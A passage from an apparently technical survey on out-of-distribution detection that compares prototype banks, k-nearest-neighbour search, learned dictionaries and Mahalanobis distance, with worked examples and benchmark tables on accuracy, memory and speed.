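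Keeping 80% of the images worked better than keeping 50% in all 12 comparisons, even though it let more defective patches into the bank in 11 of them. Strict filtering probably removes unusual but normal patches that the detector needs. A builder could instead aim to cover, say, 99% of the training examples within $r$. The bound still holds for any input whose nearest training example is covered.

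### Why the number can grow exponentially

The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of independent ways its examples vary. It can be far smaller than the length of the embedding. For instance, photographs of one object that differ only in viewing angle and brightness have an intrinsic dimension of about two, even if each embedding has 512 numbers.

Suppose the ID data fills a cube with sides of length 1 in $D$ dimensions. Each prototype covers a ball of radius $r$, which fits inside a cube with sides of length $2r$, so its volume is at most $(2r)^D$. Covering the whole data cube therefore takes at least $1/(2r)^D$ prototypes.

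| Intrinsic dimension | At least this many for r = 0.1 | At least this many for r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 25 | 100 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 10 billion |

Halving the radius multiplies the minimum number of prototypes by $2^D$. In ten dimensions, few training sets contain enough examples to cover the cube this finely, even if the detector stores all of them.

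A detector may not need such a small radius, however. If held-out ID inputs lie within 0.1 of the training set and OOD inputs are at least 1 away, any covering radius below 0.9 separates them perfectly. If OOD inputs can be as close as 0.3, the radius must be below 0.2 to guarantee separation. In a large five-dimensional dataset, reducing the radius from 0.9 to 0.2 takes roughly $4.5^5$, or 1,800, times as many prototypes. Near-OOD detection can therefore need a much larger bank than far-OOD detection on the same ID data. A wide gap between ID and OOD inputs might also explain why PGR-MOOD's accuracy hardly changed between 2 and 16 prototypes.

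### When the average lies where there is no data

Averaging can put a prototype where no ID input appears, as in the earlier example with ID values of −1 and +1. The next table compares the mean with real examples for a class split evenly between −3 and +3, with an OOD input at 0.

| Bank | Score of ID inputs at −3 | Score of ID inputs at +3 | Score of an OOD input at 0 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
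| The mean, 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One real example, −3 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Two prototypes, −3 and +3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Two prototypes solve the problem. The Mahalanobis distance wouldn't solve it, because it divides the distance from the mean by the spread of the class, which leaves the centre at 0.

The middle row shows the benefit of using real examples as prototypes. A single real example also summarizes this class poorly, but it can't give an OOD input a lower score than the full training set would. The mean can, because it violates the first half of the bound. The input at 0 is 3 away from every training example but 0 away from the mean.

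Real classes can have similar gaps, such as between front and side photographs of an object. A good encoder may bring the two groups together, in which case one mean is enough. Otherwise, the builder has to look for separate groups, as PID and APM do during training.

### Rare groups behind a good average

A small bank may represent common ID inputs well but leave out a rare group. If a group makes up 1% of the training set, a bank of 100 randomly chosen examples has a 37% chance of containing none of it, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$.

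A detector can do well on standard measures while rejecting every input from a rare ID group. Suppose 98% of ID inputs come from a common group and score between 0 and 1, the other 2% come from a rare group and score 5, and every OOD input scores 4. Each OOD input then outranks 98% of ID inputs, so the AUROC is 0.98. The threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs is below 1, so the detector catches every OOD input and FPR95 is 0%, but it also rejects the entire rare group.

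Yet the detector wrongly flags the entire rare group and about 3% of the common one, which together give the intended overall false-alarm rate of 5%. If the rare group were patients with an uncommon anatomy, the detector would be useless for them. Giving the group one prototype would raise AUROC only from 0.98 to 1, so a builder comparing averages could easily decide to leave it out. Measuring false alarms separately for each known group reveals the problem, but it requires group labels.

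Greedy selection is better at finding rare groups because they are often far from everything else, but it also tends to select mistakes in the data for the same reason. *TailedCore* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied training sets in which some products had as few as one image and images of common products sometimes showed defects. Greedy selection favoured both the rare products and the defects. A standard outlier filter removed the defects, but also most of the patches from rare products.

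TailedCore separates defects from rare products using whole images. A scratch affects a few patches and barely changes an image's average embedding, while a different product changes it a lot. TailedCore uses these averages to estimate how many training images show the same product. It then builds one bank from filtered patches and another from all the patches of rare products, and combines them. TailedCore beat earlier detectors in most of the tests, but it assumes that every image of a rare product is normal, so a defect in one of those images would enter the bank.

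### Adding prototypes after a false alarm

False alarms also show where a bank has gaps. Abbas and colleagues used them to fill gaps in PatchCore banks after deployment. When a reviewer marks a flagged image as normal, the detector adds the image's patches to the bank. In their experiments, they used the correct labels to simulate the reviewer and measured AUROC on images that never entered the bank.

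| Product | AUROC before | After adding all patches | After adding only unfamiliar patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toothbrush | 0.826 | 0.972 | 0.927 |
| Metal nut | 0.900 | 0.998 | 0.989 |
| Pill | 0.928 | 0.905 | 0.935 |
| Grid | 0.866 | 0.819 | 0.835 |

The toothbrush bank had only 470 entries from 60 training images, and about 13 reviews were enough to fill its gaps. For pills and grids, adding every patch made detection worse. An extra prototype can only lower distances, and it does so for nearby OOD inputs as well as ID ones, so one that fills no gap can make detection worse overall. Abbas and colleagues added only patches whose distance from the bank was above the median for normal patches, which prevented significant harm in every category except grid.

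When the bank started with ten normal images per product and used the same rule, corrections significantly improved results in 12 of the 15 categories. Small banks are also the most vulnerable to a reviewer's mistake. A ten-image bank has 78 entries, and accepting one defective image without the rule would add 784 patches, some showing the defect.

### Building OOD prototypes from test inputs

A bank can also store examples of OOD inputs. *DynProto* collects them during testing, without a reviewer or labelled OOD data. It relies on the observation that OOD inputs which the classifier assigns to the same class often resemble each other, so an obvious OOD input can help identify a similar one that the detector would otherwise accept.

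DynProto works in four steps:

1. For the first five batches of 512 inputs, an ordinary detector based on class probabilities picks out likely OOD inputs.
2. The embedding of each one goes into a cache for the ID class that the classifier assigned to it. A cache holds 30 embeddings, and new ones push out the oldest.
3. A clustering algorithm groups the embeddings in each cache, and the average of each group becomes an OOD prototype.
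4. After the first five batches, DynProto uses its own score to pick the inputs to store.

The ID prototypes are class means from the training data, and they stay fixed. For an input with embedding $v$, ID prototypes $p_i$ and OOD prototypes $q_j$, let

$$A = \sum_i e^{\cos(v,\, p_i)/T}, \qquad B = \sum_j e^{\cos(v,\, q_j)/T}, \qquad s(x) = \frac{K B}{A + K B}.$$

$T$ controls how much the closest prototypes dominate, and $K = 5$ gives the OOD prototypes extra weight. A higher $s(x)$ means the input is more OOD, the reverse of the published score, which is $1 - s(x)$. An input with $A = 10$ and $B = 0.2$ has $s(x) = 0.09$, and one with $A = 2$ and $B = 4$ has $s(x) = 0.91$.

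DynProto averaged an AUROC of 0.937 and an FPR95 of 21.1% over six OOD datasets, with ImageNet as the ID dataset and CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, as the encoder. The best earlier results were 0.900 and 33.7%. The paper's abstract gives the improvement in FPR95 as 11.6 percentage points, but its table shows 12.6. The largest gain was on SSB-hard, a near-OOD dataset, where FPR95 fell from 70.8% to 37.5%. The updates lower throughput only slightly, from 453 to 429 images per second, and add 22 megabytes of memory.

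Most of the gain comes from collecting the examples, not clustering them. On the far-OOD datasets, FPR95 was 42.6% for the initial detector, 9.8% with every cached embedding as its own prototype, and 9.5% with clustering. Clustering helped more on near-OOD data, where it lowered FPR95 from 48.1% to 44.3%.

Abbas and colleagues tried something similar with a second bank of confirmed defects, but AUROC fell by 0.226 on pills and 0.299 on screws. They found that a bank built from about 28 defective images made large areas of normal appearance look defective. DynProto may avoid this because it compares whole images of different things, while a defective screw looks normal almost everywhere.

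### Mistaken updates and the order of inputs

DynProto's main results come from test sets that mix many OOD inputs with the ID ones in random order, and its accuracy depends heavily on that mixture. The next table shows FPR95 with ImageNet as ID and a texture collection as OOD. NegLabel, the comparison method, uses a fixed list of text labels unrelated to the ID classes.

| ID inputs per OOD input | DynProto | NegLabel |
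|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8% | 42.1% |
| 50 | 15.9% | 44.1% |
| 100 | 29.2% | 43.8% |
| 500 | 67.0% | 44.4% |

At an ID-to-OOD ratio of 500 to 1, a batch of 512 contains about one OOD input. The paper attributes the drop in accuracy to a lack of varied OOD examples. Mistaken updates probably contribute too, because DynProto chooses what to store by splitting every batch into a more normal and a less normal group, even when nearly all of the batch is ID. Adding random-noise images to the test data gave DynProto images to put in the less normal group and reduced FPR95 from 67% to 39%. This is a serious limitation because many deployed detectors receive few OOD inputs.

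One mistaken update can also cause others. Once an unusual ID input becomes an OOD prototype, similar ID inputs get higher scores and are more likely to enter the cache. Rare ID groups would be most at risk. In one test, contaminating the caches with 800 crops of ID images at the start raised FPR95 only from 21.1% to 22.5%.

As with BaCa's dictionaries, an image's score depends on the inputs that came before it. The first OOD inputs of a new kind have no earlier examples to be compared with, and when a kind returns after a long absence, its examples may no longer be in the cache. In *DynProto*'s tests with OOD datasets arriving one after another, discarding the oldest entries worked better than discarding those that looked least OOD, because the second method let early examples fill the caches and keep newer kinds out.

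Each new OOD prototype adds to $B$, which raises the score of every input, including ID ones. A threshold fixed before deployment would therefore produce more false alarms as the caches fill. FPR95 doesn't show this because it uses a threshold calculated from the ID test scores after the run.

### Rebuilding the bank when the ID data changes

DynProto adapts to new kinds of OOD input, but not to new kinds of ID input. If a factory introduces a new product, its images will look OOD, enter the caches and make the detector more likely to flag later images of the product. Someone has to confirm that the product is ID and add it to the bank.

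The simplest way to update the bank with new data is to pool the old and new training data and rerun the greedy selection, which requires keeping all the old data. Jung, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Bounded Continuation of Greedy Sampling for Continual Anomaly Detection*, avoid this with ContCore. It first picks the new examples furthest from the current bank, then runs a mostly greedy selection on the old bank and the new picks together to bring the bank back to a fixed size.

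Errors can build up over repeated updates. When an update drops an example, it keeps another entry within some radius of it, but the next update may drop that entry too. By the triangle inequality, the radii add up, so ten updates with a radius of 0.1 could leave an old example up to 1 away from the nearest entry in the bank.

The measured errors were much smaller than this worst case. After ten product categories, the distance between ContCore's bank and one built from all the data at once was 4.4, compared with a bound of 19.0. The distance had been 4.9 after two categories. However, the bank in this test grew by 150 entries per category, so the result doesn't show how quickly a fixed-size bank would get worse.

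The detection tests used a fixed size of 20,000 entries for all 15 categories of MVTec AD. ContCore averaged an AUROC of 0.984, the same as a version of PatchCore that was given the number of updates in advance and could divide its memory accordingly. When the images arrived one at a time, ContCore scored 0.972 and that version of PatchCore scored 0.912. Larger banks brought little further improvement.

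ContCore depends on clean data even more than a single greedy selection does. A defective patch that enters the bank tends to be far from everything else, so later updates keep it. The method also can't detect when the factory has stopped making a product, so that product's prototypes can stay in the bank and take up space until someone removes them.

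## What is lost by storing prototypes instead of every training example?

A detector that stores prototypes instead of every training example loses information about how many examples lie near an input, and it may have no prototype for rare kinds of ID data. In comparisons that used the same encoder, compression has often reduced accuracy only slightly, and some compressed detectors have been more accurate than a search through the full training set. The memory saving is large, but the time saving is often smaller than it seems because the encoder has to run either way.

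### Searching the whole training set

k-nearest-neighbour (KNN) detection stores the embedding of every training example. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied it to image classifiers. Their detector scales every embedding to length 1 and sorts the stored embeddings by their distance from the test embedding $z$. The OOD score is the distance to the $k$-th nearest one, $z_{(k)}$:

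$$s_{\text{knn}}(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert,$$

so a higher score means more OOD.

Without the scaling, FPR95 on ImageNet was 61 percentage points worse. ID embeddings tend to be longer than OOD ones, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in fairly similar directions. For example, two embeddings of length 10 at an angle of 70 degrees are 11.5 apart. An OOD embedding of length 2 at a right angle to one of them is only 10.2 away from it, so it would count as the closer neighbour.

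KNN doesn't require the ID data to follow any particular distribution. The Mahalanobis distance to class means works best when each class is normally distributed, and Sun and colleagues found that their classes failed a statistical test for normality. With the same ResNet-50 on ImageNet, KNN reached an AUROC of 0.844 and the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.555.

### Why the k-th neighbour and not the first?

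Suppose the training embeddings lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a mistake in the data adds a stray one at 10.

| Input | Distance to the nearest | Distance to the second nearest |
|---|---|---|
| ID input at 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| OOD input at 10.2 | 0.2 | 7.2 |

With $k = 1$, the stray point makes the OOD input look more typical than the ID input, but with $k = 2$, the ID input correctly looks more typical. An input needs $k$ training examples nearby to get a low score, so fewer than $k$ stray points can't produce a low score by themselves.

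A large $k$ also has a drawback, because the method can't distinguish a genuine ID group with fewer than $k$ examples from a group of strays. Sun and colleagues used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. An ImageNet class has about 1,280 training images on average, so the 1,000th neighbour of an image in a distinct group within a class can easily lie outside that group.

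A nearest-prototype rule lacks this protection against strays, because a prototype that represents one mislabelled image counts as much as one that represents a thousand ordinary images. Using the second-nearest prototype is a poor remedy, since a well-spread bank may hold only one prototype for a genuine group. Averaging helps more, because one stray among 100 examples moves their mean by only 1% of its distance from the mean of the other 99. A builder could also count the training examples behind each prototype and drop prototypes with very few, but that would again remove rare groups.

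### The memory for 1.28 million embeddings

A ResNet-50 turns each image into 2,048 numbers, and ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images. At four bytes per number, storing the numbers for every image takes about 10.5 gigabytes.

| Stored vectors | Number | At four bytes | At eight bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every training image | 1,281,167 | 10.5 GB | 21.0 GB |
| A random 1% | 12,812 | 105 MB | 210 MB |
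| One mean per class | 1,000 | 8.2 MB | 16.4 MB |

*CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) reports that storing every training example takes about 10 GB, while *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly 20 GiB. The larger figure may come from using eight bytes per number, which would take 21.0 GB, or 19.5 GiB. Two copies at four bytes per number, such as the original array and a search index, would take the same space.

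Storing every training example is easier with smaller datasets. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, each stored as an embedding of 512 numbers, take about 102 MB. That is little for a modern graphics card but may be too much for a small device.

### A compressed score on the same embeddings

Fang and colleagues replace the search with a reconstruction error computed on embeddings. One version of their detector stores 2,048 training embeddings, called landmarks, and works as follows:

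1. Scale the input's embedding to length 1 and compute its similarity to each landmark. The similarity falls quickly with distance.
2. Apply a fixed transformation to the list of similarities.
3. Project the result onto the directions in which ID data varies most.
4. Use the part lost in the projection as the OOD score.

Another version replaces the landmarks with random projections and stores no training examples. Neither version needs a generative network. The table compares both with KNN on an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The times cover only scoring, after the encoder has finished.

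| Score | AUROC | FPR95 | Time per image | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN, every training image | 0.850 | 54.0% | 15.59 ms | about 20 GiB |
| Random projections | 0.875 | 48.6% | 0.46 ms | 93 MiB |
| 2,048 landmarks | 0.910 | 38.2% | 0.21 ms | 83 MiB |

The landmark version was about 74 times as fast as KNN and more accurate on average, though KNN had a slightly lower FPR95 on texture photographs (11.8% compared with 13.2%).

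The choice of landmarks made a large difference. The training images on which the classifier was least confident worked best, with an AUROC of 0.910. Random landmarks gave 0.872, and the most confidently classified images, which are the more typical examples, gave 0.838, lower than KNN. Fang and colleagues argue that uncertain images lie near the edge of the ID data, where random selection leaves the largest gaps. This may not apply to a nearest-prototype rule, which uses its stored examples differently.

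### A learned dictionary for text

Gulati, Dong and colleagues (2024) tested compression more directly in *Out-of-Distribution Detection through Soft Clustering with Non-Negative Kernel Regression*. Their method, NNK-Means, learns a dictionary of cluster centres and rebuilds each embedding as a weighted sum of a few nearby centres, with no negative weights. The OOD score is again the reconstruction error.

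Combining centres lets a small dictionary represent more inputs accurately than a nearest-prototype rule can. With plain vectors and centres at (1, 0) and (0, 1), an input at (0.6, 0.5) is 0.64 from the nearer centre, but weights of 0.6 and 0.5 rebuild it exactly. An input at (−0.5, 0.6) would need a negative weight, which isn't allowed, so its error is still 0.5. However, an OOD input between two unrelated ID groups may also be easy to rebuild. Using only nearby centres reduces that risk.

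The experiments used four text collections: newsgroup posts, banking queries, requests to a digital assistant (CLINC150) and news articles (AG News). CLINC150 has its own OOD queries. In the other three, some classes served as ID and the rest as OOD. All the methods in the table used the same Sentence-BERT encoder, fine-tuned on the ID classes. AUROC is averaged over the ID splits, and the times are for scoring a whole test set, excluding the encoder's running time.

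| Dataset | AUROC, KNN | AUROC, k-means | AUROC, NNK-Means | Time, KNN | Time, k-means | Time, NNK-Means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.807 | 0.813 | 0.808 | 1.41 s | 0.25 s | 0.23 s |
| Banking77 | 0.926 | 0.926 | 0.929 | 1.68 s | 0.49 s | 0.44 s |
| CLINC150 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.982 | 7.01 s | 0.72 s | 0.60 s |
| AG News | 0.884 | 0.885 | 0.886 | 18.50 s | 0.89 s | 1.44 s |

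Compression lost essentially no accuracy in these tests. On CLINC150, NNK-Means stored 2,000 centres instead of 15,000 training examples, which took 87% less memory. Another version penalises centres that few examples use and deletes those that become unused, so rare groups are most at risk of losing their centres. On 20 Newsgroups, with a quarter of the classes as in-distribution, this version kept fewer than 100 centres, 97% less than KNN, and performed about as well.

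The abstract gives the largest speed-up as 11 times, which matches the result on CLINC150, but the pruned version was 19 times as fast as KNN on AG News, the largest collection. Compression doesn't always make detection faster. A version with a separate dictionary for each class took 86 seconds on CLINC150, 12 times as long as KNN, because it went through the 150 dictionaries one after another.

With the fine-tuned encoder, ordinary k-means, which sorts the training examples into clusters and stores each cluster's mean, did about as well as the more elaborate NNK-Means. NNK-Means had a clearer advantage without fine-tuning, scoring 0.725 on 20 Newsgroups with half the classes as in-distribution, compared with 0.691 for KNN and 0.686 for k-means.

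Two details favour the compressed methods. Gulati and colleagues ran KNN only with $k = 1$, so the comparison can't show how much performance is lost by giving up a larger $k$. They also chose the number of centres by AUROC on validation data that contained OOD examples, which someone building a detector in practice might not have.

### One stored direction per class

Yang and colleagues compress much further, to one vector for each class. Their detector first removes the part of an embedding that points along the classifier's weights for the predicted class. For ID images of that class, the remainder tends to point in a characteristic direction, so the detector stores the average direction and measures the angle between it and a new image's remainder. The full method, CORE, also uses a measure of the classifier's confidence, but the table below shows the direction score alone.

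The last column shows results for the Mahalanobis distance to class means, with embeddings first scaled to length 1. Each figure is an average AUROC over eight OOD datasets. KNN and the class means use the whole training set, while the directions for ImageNet come from only about 13 images per class.

| Encoder and ID data | KNN | One direction per class | Class means |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.795 | 0.843 | 0.839 |
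| ViT-B, ImageNet | 0.778 | 0.823 | 0.848 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 0.859 | 0.882 | 0.902 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.815 | 0.753 | 0.811 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.808 | 0.763 | 0.809 |

On ImageNet, both compressed scores, class means and single directions, beat KNN with all three encoders. On CIFAR-100, class means roughly matched KNN, but single directions did clearly worse. KNN's full search of the training examples is therefore not an upper limit on accuracy. Both compressed scores use class labels, which KNN ignores, and the direction score also uses the classifier's weights.

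A lack of scaling probably explains much of why class means performed poorly in the 2022 comparison. Yang and colleagues, using 1% of ImageNet and a ResNet-50, measured an AUROC of 0.636 for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance and 0.825 after scaling.

### Keeping a random sample

The simplest way to store less is to keep a random part of the training set. With 1% of ImageNet, Sun and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.846, compared with 0.844 for the full set. With an encoder trained to pull images of the same class together, the AUROC was 0.906 for the sample and 0.909 for the full set.

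They reduced $k$ from 1,000 to 10 when they shrank the bank. The distance to the 1,000th nearest of 1,281,167 images is the radius that contains 0.078% of the training set, and the distance to the 10th nearest of 12,812 estimates the same radius. The smaller count is noisier, varying randomly by about 32% instead of 3%. But in data with an intrinsic dimension of 10, the number of neighbours grows with the tenth power of the radius, so a 32% error in the count changes the radius by only 3% or 4%.

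Yang and colleagues found much larger losses from random samples:

| Encoder | AUROC with 1% of ImageNet | With 10% | With 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.730 | 0.733 | 0.795 |
| ViT-B | 0.448 | 0.370 | 0.778 |
| Swin-B | 0.836 | 0.714 | 0.859 |

The two sets of experiments used different OOD data, so their AUROC levels aren't comparable, but the change from 100% to 1% should be similar for the ResNet-50. The difference may come from $k$, which Yang and colleagues don't report. If $k$ stayed large while the bank shrank to 13 images per class, the search would have reached far into other classes. A large $k$ doesn't easily explain why 10% did worse than 1% on two encoders. Yang and colleagues attribute that result to hubness, a tendency in high-dimensional data for a few points to be near neighbours of many others, including OOD inputs.

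A builder who plans to sample should therefore scale $k$ with the bank and test several sizes on the encoder in question.

### Approximate search

A search can also get faster without discarding any examples. FAISS, a widely used vector search library, offers exact search, which compares the input with every stored vector, and faster approximate methods. One common approximate method groups the vectors into clusters in advance and searches only the clusters whose centres are closest to the input.

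If ImageNet's embeddings were divided into 1,000 equal clusters, searching the nearest 10 would take 1,000 comparisons with cluster centres and about 12,800 with stored vectors, 93 times fewer in total than an exact search. The centres serve as prototypes for narrowing the search, but the final score still uses individual training examples. The full set of vectors has to stay in memory unless the index also compresses them.

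If an approximate search misses a true neighbour, the $k$-th distance it finds can only be too large. This raises scores and can cause false alarms on ID inputs. Setting the threshold with the same approximate search corrects for the average increase, but not for the larger increases on some inputs.

Sun and colleagues point out, citing earlier work on FAISS, that approximate search can handle billions of images in milliseconds, but their own timings used FAISS's exact index. Approximate search may also not help on a small bank. In *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) saw no speed-up from FAISS on MNIST's handwritten digits and kept the exact search.

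### How much time the encoder takes

Sun and colleagues measured 7.04 milliseconds per ImageNet image for the classifier alone. Adding a search through the full training set raised this to 10.31 milliseconds, while searching 1% of it added no measurable time. Compressing the training set could therefore cut the total time by at most 32%.

Fang and colleagues measured a slower search, at 15.59 milliseconds. Adding the same 7.04 milliseconds for the encoder gives a rough total of 22.6 milliseconds with KNN and 7.3 with landmarks. KNN therefore takes about three times as long overall, although its scoring step alone takes 74 times as long. The light version of DDPM-OOD took 3.62 seconds per image, about 160 times as long as the slower KNN total, though on different hardware. Most of the speedup over reconstruction comes from using stored embeddings, and storing fewer of them adds much less.

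Lindner and colleagues compared KNN with class means, using the same encoders, on a task related to OOD detection. Their system tries rotations and other transformations of an input, then passes the version with the lowest OOD score to a classifier. The table shows how much longer each method takes than a score based only on the classifier's outputs, and the combined size of the model and the stored data.

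| Data | Time per input without stored examples | Extra, class means | Extra, KNN | Size, class means | Size, KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.89 ms | 4% | 26% | 18.8 MB | 229.7 MB |
| EMNIST characters | 0.90 ms | none | 21% | 18.9 MB | 217.1 MB |
| TU Berlin sketches | 5.82 ms | 4% | 6% | 10.0 MB | 40.8 MB |
| ModelNet10 3D objects | 35.84 ms | 7% | 4% | 5.6 MB | 12.6 MB |

The search added noticeable running time for the small, fast networks but hardly any for the slow one. Class means took slightly longer than KNN on ModelNet10, which is probably measurement noise. Some form of KNN gave the highest classification accuracy on three of the datasets, and class means did on TU Berlin. These results measure how well a score guides the choice of transformation, so they are only indirect evidence about detection.

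### When full search is worth keeping

Full search works well when the embeddings fit comfortably in memory and the encoder takes most of the running time. It doesn't require class labels or a choice of how many groups to divide the ID data into. It also keeps rare groups in the bank, although the detector accepts new inputs from a rare group only if $k$ is smaller than the number of stored examples in that group.

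Storing every training example also suits ID data that changes often. Adding an example means appending one embedding, and removing a mistake or a withdrawn patient record means deleting one. If the bank stores averages instead, the builder has to recompute every average that included the deleted example.

Compression is more useful on small devices, on graphics cards that must also hold other models, and for single inputs that need a fast answer. An exact search has to read all 10.5 GB of ImageNet embeddings even for one image, but a single read can serve a large batch.

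Compression matters most when each comparison is slow. At the 0.006 seconds per FGW comparison assumed earlier for PGR-MOOD, comparing a new molecule with 12,800 training molecules would take 77 seconds, versus the 3 seconds assumed for a reconstruction. A detector that compares whole graphs therefore needs a small bank to be faster than reconstruction, but one that compares embeddings can often keep every training example.

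A builder who plans to store only prototypes can still run the full search over every training example once on held-out data, and use the result as a reference for the false alarms in each known in-distribution group.

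## How does a prototype score differ from a density estimate?

A density estimate scores an input by how densely ID data lies around it, while a prototype score uses only the distance to the nearest stored item. The two rank inputs almost identically when the ID data forms round clusters of equal size and spread, but can disagree strongly otherwise. Here, higher scores mean more OOD, so the density score is the negative log density.

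### From a mixture of Gaussians to the nearest prototype

Suppose the ID data forms $K$ equally common clusters, one around each prototype, and each cluster is a round Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. An embedding $z$ of $D$ numbers, at distance $d_k$ from prototype $k$, then has the density

$$p(z) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (2\pi\sigma^2)^{-D/2}\, e^{-d_k^2/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

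Let $m$ be the smallest of the values $d_k^2/(2\sigma^2)$, which is the scaled squared distance to the nearest prototype. The largest exponential in the sum is $e^{-m}$. All $K$ exponentials together therefore add up to at least $e^{-m}$ and at most $Ke^{-m}$. Taking logarithms gives

$$m - \log K \;\le\; -\log p(z) - C \;\le\; m, \qquad C = \log K + \tfrac{D}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2).$$

The constant $C$ is the same for every input, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Apart from $C$, the two scores differ by at most $\log K$. The same argument works for embeddings of length 1, where CIDER and PALM use von Mises-Fisher distributions instead of Gaussians.

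For example, with $K = 3$, $\sigma = 1$ and prototypes at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 4, the difference is at most $\log 3 \approx 1.10$.

| Input | Scaled squared distances to the three prototypes | Prototype score | Density score minus C | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a prototype | 0, 8, 8 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Outside the triangle, 2 beyond a corner | 2, 14, 18 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
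| Halfway along a side | 2, 2, 6 | 2.00 | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Centre of the triangle | 2.67, 2.67, 2.67 | 2.67 | 1.57 | 1.10 |

The prototype score ranks the triangle's centre as more OOD than the point outside the triangle. The density score does the opposite, because all three clusters contribute density at the centre. If OOD inputs tend to fall between classes, like a fox between cats and dogs, the prototype score works better.

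A prototype score and a density estimate can rank two inputs in opposite orders only if the inputs' prototype scores are within $\log K$ of each other, where $K$ is the number of prototypes. In many dimensions, this margin is small compared with the spread of the scores. With 512 features and $\sigma = 1$, ID inputs have scaled squared distances of about 256 from the centre of their cluster, with a standard deviation of 16, while $\log K$ is only 4.6 for 100 prototypes.

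### What the nearest prototype leaves out

Real clusters differ in size and spread. If cluster $k$ has weight $w_k$ (its share of the data) and standard deviation $\sigma_k$, its contribution to the density gives the score

$$\frac{d_k^2}{2\sigma_k^2} + D\log\sigma_k - \log w_k,$$

plus a constant. A plain prototype score keeps $d_k$ and drops the rest.

A prototype score ignores how much of the data each group contains, which can be an advantage. A density estimate makes rare ID groups look more OOD. If one group has 1% of the data and another with the same spread has the other 99%, the negative log-density is 4.6 higher at the centre of the rare group. Prototypes represent both groups equally well.

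Dropping the spread is more often harmful. In one dimension, suppose one input is 4 away from the center of a tight cluster with $\sigma = 1$ and another is 6 away from the center of a wide cluster with $\sigma = 3$. The prototype score ranks the first input as more typical, although it is four standard deviations out and the second is only two. With equal cluster weights, the density scores are 8 and 3.1, so the density estimate ranks the second input as more typical.

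In many dimensions, however, the term $D\log\sigma_k$ causes a different problem. With 512 features, doubling a cluster's spread adds 355 to the score of every input in it, about 22 times the normal variation between ID inputs. If the wide cluster holds less than 5% of the data, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs will probably reject the whole cluster. If the wide cluster holds half the data, the threshold rises so far that the detector also accepts OOD inputs well outside the tight cluster. A builder can avoid both problems by dividing the distance to each prototype by its cluster's spread and leaving out the logarithm. The resulting score is no longer a density estimate, but it still accounts for how widely each cluster varies.

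Third, a prototype score discards direction. A cluster may be long in one direction and thin in another, but plain distance gives points equally far from the prototype the same score in either direction.

### Class means with a shared covariance

The Mahalanobis distance takes direction into account. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied it to the features of trained classifiers. Their detector stores the mean $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how features vary around their class means and how they vary together. The OOD score is

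$$s(x) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c).$$

If every class is a Gaussian with the same covariance $\Sigma$, the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean equals twice the negative log density under that class, up to a constant. The constant includes the spread term, $\log\det\Sigma$, because all the classes share $\Sigma$.

A two-dimensional embedding is enough to show how the distance can reverse a Euclidean ranking. Suppose a class has mean (0, 0) and two uncorrelated features with variances 16 and 1.

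| Input | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4 | 16/16 = 1 |
| (0, 3) | 3 | 9/1 = 9 |

The input at (4, 0) is further away but lies in a direction where the class varies a lot, so it is more typical under the Mahalanobis score.

Dividing the first feature by 4 would turn these inputs into (1, 0) and (0, 3), and ordinary distance would then rank them the same way Mahalanobis distance does. *ReMaD* (2026) describes the general form of this step, whitening, which also removes correlations between features. A Mahalanobis detector is therefore a nearest-prototype detector in whitened space, with one prototype per class. The builder inverts the covariance once per model, as *TrustMix* (2026) notes, and can whiten the class means at the same time.

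For ImageNet with 2,048 features, the covariance matrix adds 16.8 MB to the 8.2 MB of class means, so the detector stores about 25 MB. Whitening an embedding and comparing it with every mean takes about 6 million multiplications, roughly 420 times fewer than comparing it with every training example.

A separate covariance for each class would describe the data more closely, but 1,000 of them would take 16.8 GB, more than the 10.5 GB needed for all the training embeddings. There is also too little data to estimate them, which is why *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) shares one covariance across classes. The average ImageNet class has fewer images than the embedding has features, so its covariance matrix would have no inverse.

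With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, Lee and colleagues' basic score reached an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.899 for the classifier's highest class probability. Their full method reached 0.991. It combines scores from several layers and slightly changes each image to lower its score, which requires a backward pass through the network for every input.

A few outliers in the training data can distort the covariance. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) shows that outliers in the direction of OOD inputs can shrink the measured distance to those inputs. For example, if 99 training values have mean 0 and variance 1, adding one value at 30 raises the variance to about 10. An OOD input at 6 then scores about 3 instead of 36.

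### Why the length of an embedding matters

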